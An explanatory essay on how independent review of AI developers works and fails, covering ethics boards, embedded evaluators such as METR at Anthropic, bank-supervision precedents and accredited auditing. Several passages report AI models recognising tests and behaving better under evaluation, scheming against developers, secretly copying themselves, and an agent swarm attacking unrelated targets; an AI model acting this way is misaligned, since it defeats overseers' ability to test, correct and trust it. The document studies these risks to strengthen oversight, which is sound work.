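# Independent external review of AI systems and research: what makes a review body credible and how reviews fail

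## What independent review is and when a verdict carries information

Independent external review means having someone outside a project judge whether it is ethical or safe. Medical researchers go through it before they experiment on people, and companies go through a version of it every year when auditors check their accounts. AI developers have also begun to let outside organisations test some of their models. A developer that declares its own model safe is judging itself, and the public cannot see much of the evidence because it is held inside the company.

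In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to confirm any slowdown, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* At the time, there was no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of an AI company.

An independent review involves three parties, which *Three party relationship*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), calls the "responsible party", the "practitioner" and the "users". The responsible party is the reviewed organisation, which is the company, laboratory or research group whose work is in question. The practitioner is the review body, which is the person, committee or organisation that judges the work. The users rely on the verdict without seeing the evidence, as a patient does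 when deciding whether to join a drug trial or a hospital does when buying an AI system.

A review must have users other than the party being reviewed. Under the accounting framework that ICAEW describes in *The five elements*, an engagement qualifies as assurance only if at least one intended user is someone other than the responsible party. A consultant who privately tells a company what is wrong with its model is therefore giving advice, however thorough the work. The Australian standard in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014) defines the purpose of assurance as raising the confidence of those outside users. Most of the difficulty with review arises because confidence can rise without being deserved, and this problem is worse when the users are strangers. ICAEW warns that a report on a public website may reach readers who do not fully appreciate its purpose,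 and most readers of a published verdict on a widely used AI model are in that position.

### Four kinds of review

The word "review" covers several activities with different questions behind them. Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot to people with depression.

- Ethics review happens before the work starts. If the company plans a trial on patients, a committee reads the plan and asks whether the risks are acceptable and whether the patients will understand what they are agreeing to.
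- A safety evaluation measures what the model does. An evaluator (an outside organisation that tests AI models) might run thousands of simulated conversations with suicidal users and count the harmful answers. Evaluators also assess risk reports, in which a developer sets out its own argument about how dangerous its models are and why.
- An audit compares an organisation's claims or conduct with a stated standard. The auditor might check whether the company ran the tests that its safety policy promises, and whether anyone with authority read the results.
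- An accident investigation starts after harm. If a patient dies, investigators work backwards from the death through logs, decisions and interviews. They at least know that something went wrong, which the other reviewers have to find out.

A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. An auditor can truthfully report that a company followed its safety policy even if the policy is poor, and a model can do well in testing even if its developer protects it poorly from theft.

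People in AI also use these terms more loosely than this list suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming a specific claim and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model or the organisation behind it. Its "frontier AI audit" combines the two and depends on deep access to unpublished company information. It is meant for companies whose models are no more than about a year behind the best available.

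### Where the institutional review board came from

The institutional review board, or IRB, is the US form of research ethics committee. Hospitals and universities usually run their own, and the board must approve a covered study on people before the study begins. The Nuremberg Code, which grew out of the trials of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, made each experimenter personally responsible for the quality of a subject's consent and did not provide for a committee. In 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, began to require panel approval for clinical research in its own facilities, according to Homedes and Ugalde (2025) in *¿Esperamos demasiado de los comités de ética en investigación existentes?* Few other institutions had such a system by the 1960s, although NIH had asked for one, according to the National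 Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). So in February 1966 the Surgeon General required any institution seeking a clinical research grant to arrange prior review by a committee of the investigator's "institutional associates", under the policy in NIH's *Surgeon General's Directives*. Later that year Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published 22 examples of ethically doubtful experiments by respected researchers. According to Harkness, Lederer and Wikler in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, he left out the investigators' names to spare them criminal proceedings.

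The study that led to legislation began in 1932, when the US Public Health Service started following 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, 399 of them with syphilis. Researchers did not obtain informed consent, told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment, according to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The same agency's 1966 policy told universities to set up committees, yet in 1969 a committee at the government's disease control centre reviewed the Tuskegee study and decided to continue it. The Associated Press broke the story in 1972, an advisory panel called the study "ethically unjustified", and officials ended it a month after the panel's advice, according to USF's *Tuskegee timeline*. In 1974 the U.S. Congress passed the *National Research Act*, which required institutions applying for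 federal health research grants to have an IRB and created a national commission to work out the ethics. The commission's Belmont Report, available from the US health department as *Read the Belmont Report*, gives three principles: respect for persons (let people decide for themselves, and protect those who cannot), beneficence (do no harm, and make the balance of benefit over harm as good as possible) and justice (share the burdens and benefits of research fairly). A federal statute, *42 U.S.C. § 289a–1* (reproduced by Counsel Stack), now bars the government from funding a covered application unless a majority of the reviewing board recommends approval.

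### Why someone else should judge

The same commission also studied the boards, in a report that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published in *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978). The commission started from the premise that investigators should not be the only judges of their own research, because they care about the knowledge as well as about the subjects and so are "always in positions of potential conflict." This does not imply bad faith, since a conflict of interest is an interest that could bias a reviewer's judgement, whether or not it does.

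Still, the commission preferred boards inside the institutions that do the research to regional or national committees, because local members know the conditions there and can work closely with investigators. Such a board is independent of the study but much less independent of the employer. If independence means freedom from money, ties or powers through which the reviewed organisation could shape the verdict, a hospital's own IRB falls somewhat short of it by design.

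Beecher's article did much to bring about federal rules, but he did not advocate committees. Harkness and colleagues report that he thought an informed, conscientious and compassionate investigator protected subjects better than formal rules did, and that he doubted fully informed consent was obtainable. He had a point, since the investigator is with the patient every day, while a committee mostly sees documents. But Beecher's own examples of unethical research came from leading institutions, and a patient has no good way to tell which investigators are conscientious.

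Brundage and colleagues argue that AI developers' own assessments tend to fall short because developers do not fully understand the risks of what they build, and because competition on speed and capability puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their checks or sign off early. As evidence that outsiders help, they cite testing by the British and American government AI institutes, which found problems that developers then fixed before release. This is decent evidence that outsiders notice problems, but weaker evidence of how developers respond when acting on a finding would hurt their business, since they have little reason to resist a fix they can make before launch. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.

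### What a pass is worth

A verdict carries information only to the extent that it would have been different if the facts had been different. The following calculation illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose 20 of 100 AI systems are unsafe. A strict reviewer passes 95% of the safe systems (76 of 80) and 20% of the unsafe ones (4 of 20). Of the 80 systems that pass, 4 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 20% to 5%. A lenient reviewer passes the same 76 safe systems but also passes 80% of the unsafe ones (16 of 20). Of the 92 systems that pass, 16 are unsafe, or about 17%, so someone who relies on this reviewer learns almost nothing from a pass.

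| Reviewer | Safe systems passed (of 80) | Unsafe systems passed (of 20) | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 76 | 4 | 5% | 80% |
| Lenient | 76 | 16 | about 17% | 50% |
| Indifferent | 76 | 19 | 20% | 20% |

The chance of danger, written as odds, is 20 to 80 here, or 1 to 4. After a pass, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the share of unsafe systems that pass and divided by the share of safe systems that pass. For the strict reviewer, that is 1/4 × 0.20/0.95, or 1 to 19. The indifferent reviewer passes 95% of everything, so the two shares cancel and the odds stay at 1 to 4. A company's statement that its model is safe also leaves the odds unchanged if the company would say so either way. If the company really does hold back its unsafe models, its approval has some value, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much.

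A fail from the lenient reviewer still raises the chance of danger from 20% to 50%, so it deserves attention even when a pass does not.

If the public cannot tell whether a reviewer is strict or lenient and thinks the two equally likely, the chance of danger after a pass is about 12%. A company that chose the strict reviewer gets no credit for it, so a reviewer's independence makes a pass more informative only if the public can see it. A pass also becomes less informative if a company consults three strict reviewers and publishes any pass it gets. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, an unsafe system has a 49% chance of at least one pass. The chance of danger after a published pass is then about 11%, more than double the original 5%, even though no reviewer has lowered its standards.

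The lenient row can describe honest reviewers as well as corrupt ones, because a reviewer who sees or understands too little will let through unsafe systems at the same rate. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The model can also cause errors. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that leading models behaved differently depending on whom they appeared to be talking to, and answered more cautiously when people were presented as AI laboratory staff. The effects were small on average, but they were in the direction that makes a test too easy to pass.

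The arithmetic also holds only if the system in use is the one the reviewer examined. Developers change their models and the surrounding software constantly, and Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They would attach explicit conditions to each finding and have it lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

### Design features

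Measuring a real AI reviewer's pass rates for safe and unsafe systems would require another way of knowing which systems were unsafe, and if that existed there would be less need for the reviewer. So outsiders have to judge a review body largely by how it is set up. Eight features matter most.

- Appointment: who picks the reviewer. A company with a free choice can go in for reviewer shopping, which means trying several review bodies, or threatening to switch, to get a favourable verdict.
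- Payment: where the money comes from, and whether an unwelcome verdict costs the reviewer future work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.
- Expertise: whether the reviewers understand the work. Chiodo's demanding version is that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team.
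- Representation: whether the body includes lay members, who are neither specialists in the work nor employees of the reviewed organisation, or people who bear the risk. The U.S. Congress took an interest in this in 1974, when it gave researchers with experience of human experiments exactly five of the eleven seats on the national commission.
- Access: which documents, systems and staff the reviewer can reach.
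- Publication: whether the reviewer may publish what it finds, and whether the reviewed organisation has a redaction right, meaning a contractual right to remove material first.
- Power: whether anything has to happen after a bad verdict. An IRB can keep a covered study from starting. A reviewer whose report the company is free to ignore can only persuade.
- Security of tenure: whether the reviewed organisation can dismiss, defund or dissolve the review body after a finding it dislikes.

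A reviewer comes to understand a complicated organisation through long acquaintance and close involvement, but both can weaken the reviewer's independence. ICAEW warns of a "familiarity threat" when the same senior people review the same client for years, and of a "self-review" threat when a reviewer helps to design controls that it will later judge.

People who think about AI review weigh the features differently and fall into four main groups. Some favour embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems, documents or people, because most of what matters, in this view, cannot be seen from outside. Others want accredited auditors, overseen by a public body that can withdraw their accreditation. A third group wants reviews to include lay members and affected people, on the grounds that acceptable risk is not a purely technical question and that those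 who carry the risk should help to answer it. Sceptics suspect that review mainly serves the reviewed and the reviewers, and that review bodies are usually captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests of those they review. The four groups disagree about who should pay and choose the reviewer, what the reviewer may see and publish, whether its findings should be binding, and whether review prevents harm.

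## The case for expert evaluators working inside AI companies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet. His plan asks companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and asks their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Such agreements do little good if nobody can check that the other parties are keeping them. He therefore also wants every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and he committed Anthropic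 to this without waiting for its competitors.

Embedded evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the models and how they are trained. In November 2026, Amodei listed embedded evaluators among five things that AI legislation should contain (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

Some of the organisations that would do this work, mainly METR and Apollo Research, had already made parts of the argument. METR is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, and Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where AI models covertly work against their developers. The leaders of Transluce have since backed embedding evaluators too. All of these organisations would gain work and influence from it, so their argument deserves scrutiny.

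### Why a test of the finished model comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the developer may have been using the model internally for a long time. During that period, a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) could do serious damage, such as secretly running copies of itself or corrupting the training of its successor. METR made the general point in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Apollo adds that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

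The case for embedding evaluators in AI companies is persuasive for loss of control, but much less so for harms that begin when customers use a product. A chatbot for people with depression can't harm patients until they use it, so a thorough test just before release is early enough. The case is therefore strongest for the few companies whose unreleased models could do damage inside the company.

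Even a well-timed test of a model doesn't cover how the company uses and monitors it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses three headings from criminal investigation. "Means" covers what harmful actions the AI agents inside a company could take, "motive" covers whether they might attempt them, and "opportunity" covers whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards. An outsider who can only prompt a model can learn a fair amount about means and something about motive. Opportunity depends on facts about the company, such as whether its monitors cover every place where agents run and what staff do when an alarm goes off, so the same model could be fairly safe at one company and dangerous at another. For this reason, METR assessed companies rather than individual models and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of model releases.

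Some direct evidence shows that outsiders find problems when companies let them in. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, also found a number of vulnerabilities. Both companies employ people to look for such weaknesses, so these are good results for so little staff time. They are also a mild argument against the need for permanent placements, since short visits achieved this much. However, a visitor learns only about the safeguards in place during the visit.

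### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use. Apollo Research (2026) points out that a model capable of both deception and this "evaluation awareness" could look harmless in every test and then act differently once in use. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), reported awareness rates of 1–2% in Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. The models differ too much for these figures to show a clear trend. A more worrying result was that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it, so at least some of the good behaviour in tests was a response to being tested.

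Suppose that 4 of the 16 unsafe systems the strict reviewer caught in the earlier calculation now recognise the test and behave well until it ends. Eight unsafe systems then pass instead of four, and the chance that a system that passes is unsafe rises from 5% to almost 10%. The reviewer has no way of noticing this change, because the review itself was carried out exactly as before.

Embedding offers a partial way round this because evaluators on the inside can look at evidence other than tests. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues:

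- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- No model attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

An outsider with access to the model can check the claim about tests. Checking the other claims requires training records, logs of the model's ordinary work and knowledge of how the company monitors it. The logs are especially useful because real work gives a model less reason to treat the situation as a test. They don't remove the problem, though, since a suspicious enough model might treat everything as a possible test.

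### Who has the skill

The last step in the argument is that few people outside the companies can interpret this evidence. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could ever learn, but argues that detecting scheming takes additional skills that no company needs to build or sell a product. It says a specialist organisation can gather those skills and apply them at several companies, but only if outside review becomes normal practice, since one cooperative developer can't support such an organisation.

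A company cannot publish everything about how it trains a model, because some of the material would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access as the solution, with evaluators seeing the evidence and giving the public their reasoned conclusions and whatever evidence they can share. The public then has to trust the evaluators' judgement as well as their honesty.

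It is unclear whether anyone's judgement is yet good enough for this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She explains that companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Embedded evaluators therefore mostly have to decide what the rules should be while applying them, whereas financial auditors check accounts against rules their profession has debated for a century. This weakens the analogy with auditing more than it weakens the case for access, since better methods will probably come from people who have seen the evidence. But it is a reason not to treat an early all-clear as settled, and it makes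 publishing the evidence more important, because other researchers can then dispute the reasoning.

### What the evaluators ask for

 

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September 2026. Transluce's chief executive and chief scientist signed in a personal capacity, as did a member of METR's policy staff. The letter asks that evaluators have as much access as a company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. It also says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment may depend on the evaluator's findings. The signatories want each company to have several evaluators who are free to say where they disagree. They also want evaluators to be able to communicate directly with the board and to be protected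 from lawsuits or loss of funding after an unflattering report. The company could ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and customers' privacy.

The letter calls embedding a complement to broader outside research. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also cautions that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

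### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk, according to the fullest account of the terms, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

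METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has given up any right to veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

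Anthropic also stated that it looks for expertise and independence in an evaluator. Expertise means skill in assessing the most advanced models, including an understanding of how tests can mislead. Independence means, among other things, holding no equity in the company under evaluation. The equity rule removes one conflict of interest, since a shareholder loses money when an unfavorable report lowers the company's value, but it doesn't address friendships or hopes of a future job. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic for the arrangement to work.

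These terms give nearly the access that the open letter requests. Publication is harder to judge from the terms alone. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. White (2026) accepted on Anthropic's behalf that this makes the work hard for others to verify.

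Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI followed in November with four agreements, including one for the four-month pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, however, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the agreements fall short of employee-level access.

### The precedent of bank supervisors

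Amodei supports his proposal with a precedent from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Teams of government examiners each monitor one of the largest American banks all year, reading its internal reports and questioning its staff, often from its offices. These teams have a mixed record.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what its supervisors had missed before the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred too much to the banks. One employee reported seeing examiners captured by the banks within three weeks on the job. The report also described New York Fed staff who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and a search for consensus that watered down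 their findings. Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who would speak up, and rewarding them for it.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, was one of the specialists the New York Fed hired afterwards. It assigned her to Goldman Sachs in 2011 and fired her about seven months later. She had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide conflict-of-interest policy, and said her superiors had pressed her to change that finding. She had also secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one recording, examiners discuss a meeting with Goldman about a deal that a senior colleague had called legal but shady. One examiner suggests telling the bank that their questions were not necessarily criticism, to avoid discouraging it from disclosing such things.

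The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had fired her for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was right. The recordings cover one examiner's time at one bank, and she chose when to record. But they fit what Beim had heard from other staff. The remark about disclosure also suggests how deference can arise without bribery or bad faith, since an examiner who relies on a bank's cooperation has a reason to avoid upsetting the bank.

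Regulators guard against this by rotating lead examiners between banks after a few years and requiring examiners to disclose their finances. Since 2004 federal law has also imposed a one-year cooling-off period before senior examiners can take jobs at banks they recently supervised. The Federal Reserve extended its restrictions to more staff in 2016.

Evidence that these defences work is thin. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied banks that state and federal examiners take turns to inspect. Federal examiners downgraded the banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, so changing the reviewer can expose leniency that a single reviewer would hide. But the study found no support for the idea that hopes of a job in banking explained the states' leniency, which weakens the case for relying mainly on cooling-off periods. Rotation also means that review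 teams lose knowledge. After JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades in 2012, the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the New York Fed had spotted risks in the trading unit years earlier but had not carried out the examinations it planned. The inspector general also noted that the supervision team had since lost much of its knowledge of the unit.

There is better evidence that close supervision is useful despite the deference. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a federal regulator closed some of its local offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. If familiarity between supervisors and banks had done more harm than good, the closures should have made the banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner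 and Plosser, 2020) found that banks that received more attention from supervisors held less risky loans without growing more slowly, though the researchers worked at the New York Fed and were in effect studying their employer's usefulness.

The precedent of bank examiners supports Amodei's claim that people on the inside can reduce risk, but the law prevents a bank from sending its examiners away. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator who can be removed has more reason to avoid giving offence than Segarra's colleagues did. Legislation like that Amodei proposed in November could fix this if it gave evaluators a right to stay.

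Unlike bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential, METR can publish its conclusions and complain openly about redactions, so deference is less likely to go unnoticed. The public heard about the meeting on Goldman's deal only because Segarra secretly recorded her colleagues. However, the banking defences of rotation and cooling-off periods will be difficult to copy. The open letter's minimum conditions include neither, and if skilled evaluators are as scarce as the case for embedding assumes, there will be few people to rotate in.

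## The case for accredited auditors under a public overseer

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic's competitors can agree to less. Those who favour accredited auditing think voluntary arrangements like this one cannot last. A thorough review takes money and staff time and may delay a launch, so a company that accepts one gives an advantage to any rival that doesn't. Brundage and colleagues warn that patchy participation could penalise responsible developers and leave the public exposed to the least careful ones. They doubt that customers alone will correct this, because some developers may be years from making a profit and at least one, Safe Superintelligence, does not treat releasing products as a priority.

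The proposal would regulate AI auditors much as American law regulates the accountants who audit listed companies. AI auditors would have to be accredited, follow common standards and answer to a public overseer that inspects their work and can withdraw their accreditation. Governments would then require companies to be audited, perhaps at first only those that sell to the government.

In the earlier calculation, strict and lenient reviewers are equally common, the public can't tell them apart, and about 12% of the systems that pass are unsafe. If an overseer drove out two of every three lenient reviewers, three strict reviewers would remain for each lenient one, and the figure would fall to about 8% without any reviewer getting better. But this works only if the overseer can tell which reviewers are lenient.

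### What an audit would cover

The audits Brundage and colleagues propose cover four kinds of risk. People may misuse a model, for example to carry out cyberattacks. The model may do something its developer did not intend. Someone may steal the model or its users' data. Harm may also emerge from the way people and AI systems interact, as when a user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot. For each kind of risk, the auditor checks the company's claims and compares its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

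The auditor would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because an accurate verdict on one system can mislead people about the rest. An auditor of the company with the chatbot for people with depression might test the public version thoroughly and never hear of a version with weaker filters that the company built for one hospital chain. The company might relax a filter on the public version a week after the audit. Components that are each safe might become dangerous once an AI agent can combine them. Or the company might protect its website well but its stored models badly, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. Records of hardware use can expose some of these gaps, since they may reveal a training run that nobody mentioned.

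The standard the auditor should apply is less clear. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies an emerging consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. Current laws mostly let each company decide what its framework contains.

The simplest audit would therefore check whether a company follows its own framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, offers minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive answers to six practical questions about such reviews: who does the review, what information they may use, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, how their findings affect development and deployment, and when all this happens. A company could start with the minimalist answer to each.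 According to the paper, reviews are likely to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, and their main drawbacks are cost, security risks and damage to the company's reputation. Reputational damage is a drawback mostly for the company, since the public would learn very little from reviews that could never report embarrassing findings.

A pure compliance check rewards modest promises because, as Schwab points out in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a developer with an undemanding framework will find it easier to comply. She would also have assessors repeat the company's own tests of its models' capabilities, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is adequate to the risk. She thinks this last judgement may matter most, but concedes that no authoritative standard for it exists. Compliance checks still seem worth having in the meantime,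 since they are feasible now and would catch broken promises.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. Accountants convey this by distinguishing "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and call their cost estimates very uncertain.

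| Level | Typical length and access | What a clean report supports | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, some internal information | The system examined has no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; sample logs, decision records, interviews across departments | In the areas sampled, the company did what it said it did | Problems elsewhere; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
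| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | The company has no large undisclosed training runs and has not materially misrepresented its safeguards | Sabotage of the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping its commitments, even on the assumption that it wants to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

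At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The reader can't infer that the company is careful, or that a team with three months would also have found nothing. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model tested is the one customers use. These checks are enough to catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not deliberate deception, because the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are representative.

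AAL-3 audits require little of that trust, and AAL-4 audits require almost none. For AAL-4, the proposal borrows from arms control, and one possible use is an agreement between the United States and China. Neither level was feasible when the proposal came out in January 2026. Its estimate for AAL-3 was "possibly early 2027", if major investment began soon. For the near term, it recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 for the most advanced.

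The scale measures the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. In an AAL-3 audit, the auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. If companies advertise their level as a safety grade, the scale will do some harm by misleading readers.

Access alone doesn't determine the assurance level. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic goes well beyond what AAL-1 requires. But AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, payment from a source other than the company, and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. No such body exists for AI, so no company could reach AAL-3 today, however much access it gave.

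### An auditor of auditors

The model for the missing body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the U.S. Congress created in 2002 after Enron and other accounting scandals. An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it can fine firms or bar them. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's finished audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

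In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. An auditor can approve correct accounts on thin evidence, so these figures don't mean that 39% of company accounts were wrong. They also don't represent audits in general, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier ones. Still, financial auditors have a century of practice, detailed rules and regular inspections. New AI auditors would have none of these and would probably do worse at first.

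A sceptic can point out that auditors still fail a large share of their inspections more than two decades after reform. A supporter can reply that nobody would know this without the PCAOB, and that a company's audit committee can now compare the records of the firms it might hire.

A natural experiment provides better evidence. Some countries let the PCAOB inspect their auditors of US-listed companies, while others refused. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that auditors do better work when someone may check it. Inspection also seems to help even when companies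 pay their own auditors, as they did in both groups.

Inspection can also go wrong. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, paid a $50 million penalty to settle SEC charges that included using leaked PCAOB information. Former PCAOB employees had joined the firm, and KPMG staff learned which audits the inspectors would examine and revised the paperwork in advance. The inspected audits looked better than the ordinary ones, much as an AI model that recognises a test can perform better than it normally would. The PCAOB can also be slow to remove a bad auditor. BF Borgers, a small PCAOB-registered firm, kept hundreds of clients until May 2024, when the SEC shut it down for a fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings.

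An overseer needs protection too. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work into the SEC. The Senate dropped the plan, but the SEC's chairman then asked the PCAOB's chair to resign, and she did.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI auditing that applies some of these lessons. It would be a nonprofit that can pay more than the government does, because it would compete with AI companies for staff. Government would approve its standards. Much of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members so that no single government controlled it. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. A separate accreditation programme would certify individuals in tiers, with endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity, and would recruit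 partly from universities. Auditors would also get limited legal protection, because small firms might otherwise refuse the riskiest clients for fear of a lawsuit.

I see two gaps in the analogy.

Accounting overseers have thousands of audits to compare, while AI has only a handful of frontier developers. If each had one audit a year, an inspector would struggle to tell an auditor who falls short 20% of the time from one who falls short 40% of the time. Accounting errors also tend to surface eventually, when a company restates its profits or goes bankrupt, and the overseer can then re-examine the auditor's work. A missed flaw in an AI system might stay hidden for years, or surface only in a disaster.

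The small number of developers also makes it unclear whether a private auditing industry is worth building. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent. A government evaluator needs no fee from the company it assesses. But Brundage and colleagues don't want to depend entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility, and the institute also observes that any requirement to pass a government check is only as strong as the agency's staff and tools.

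### What the rules require in December 2026

No law in force in the European Union, California or New York sets up such a system for frontier AI. The rules and proposals differ mainly in whether they require a company to use outside reviewers or only to disclose any it uses.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Role of outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code supporting binding duties | Test models, with exceptions |
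| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Company describes how it uses them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Company describes how it uses them |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; companies signed in September 2026 | Company hires one by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Bill, not law | Independent organisations verify |
| MONITOR Act | Bill, not law | Independent organisations verify; government licenses models |
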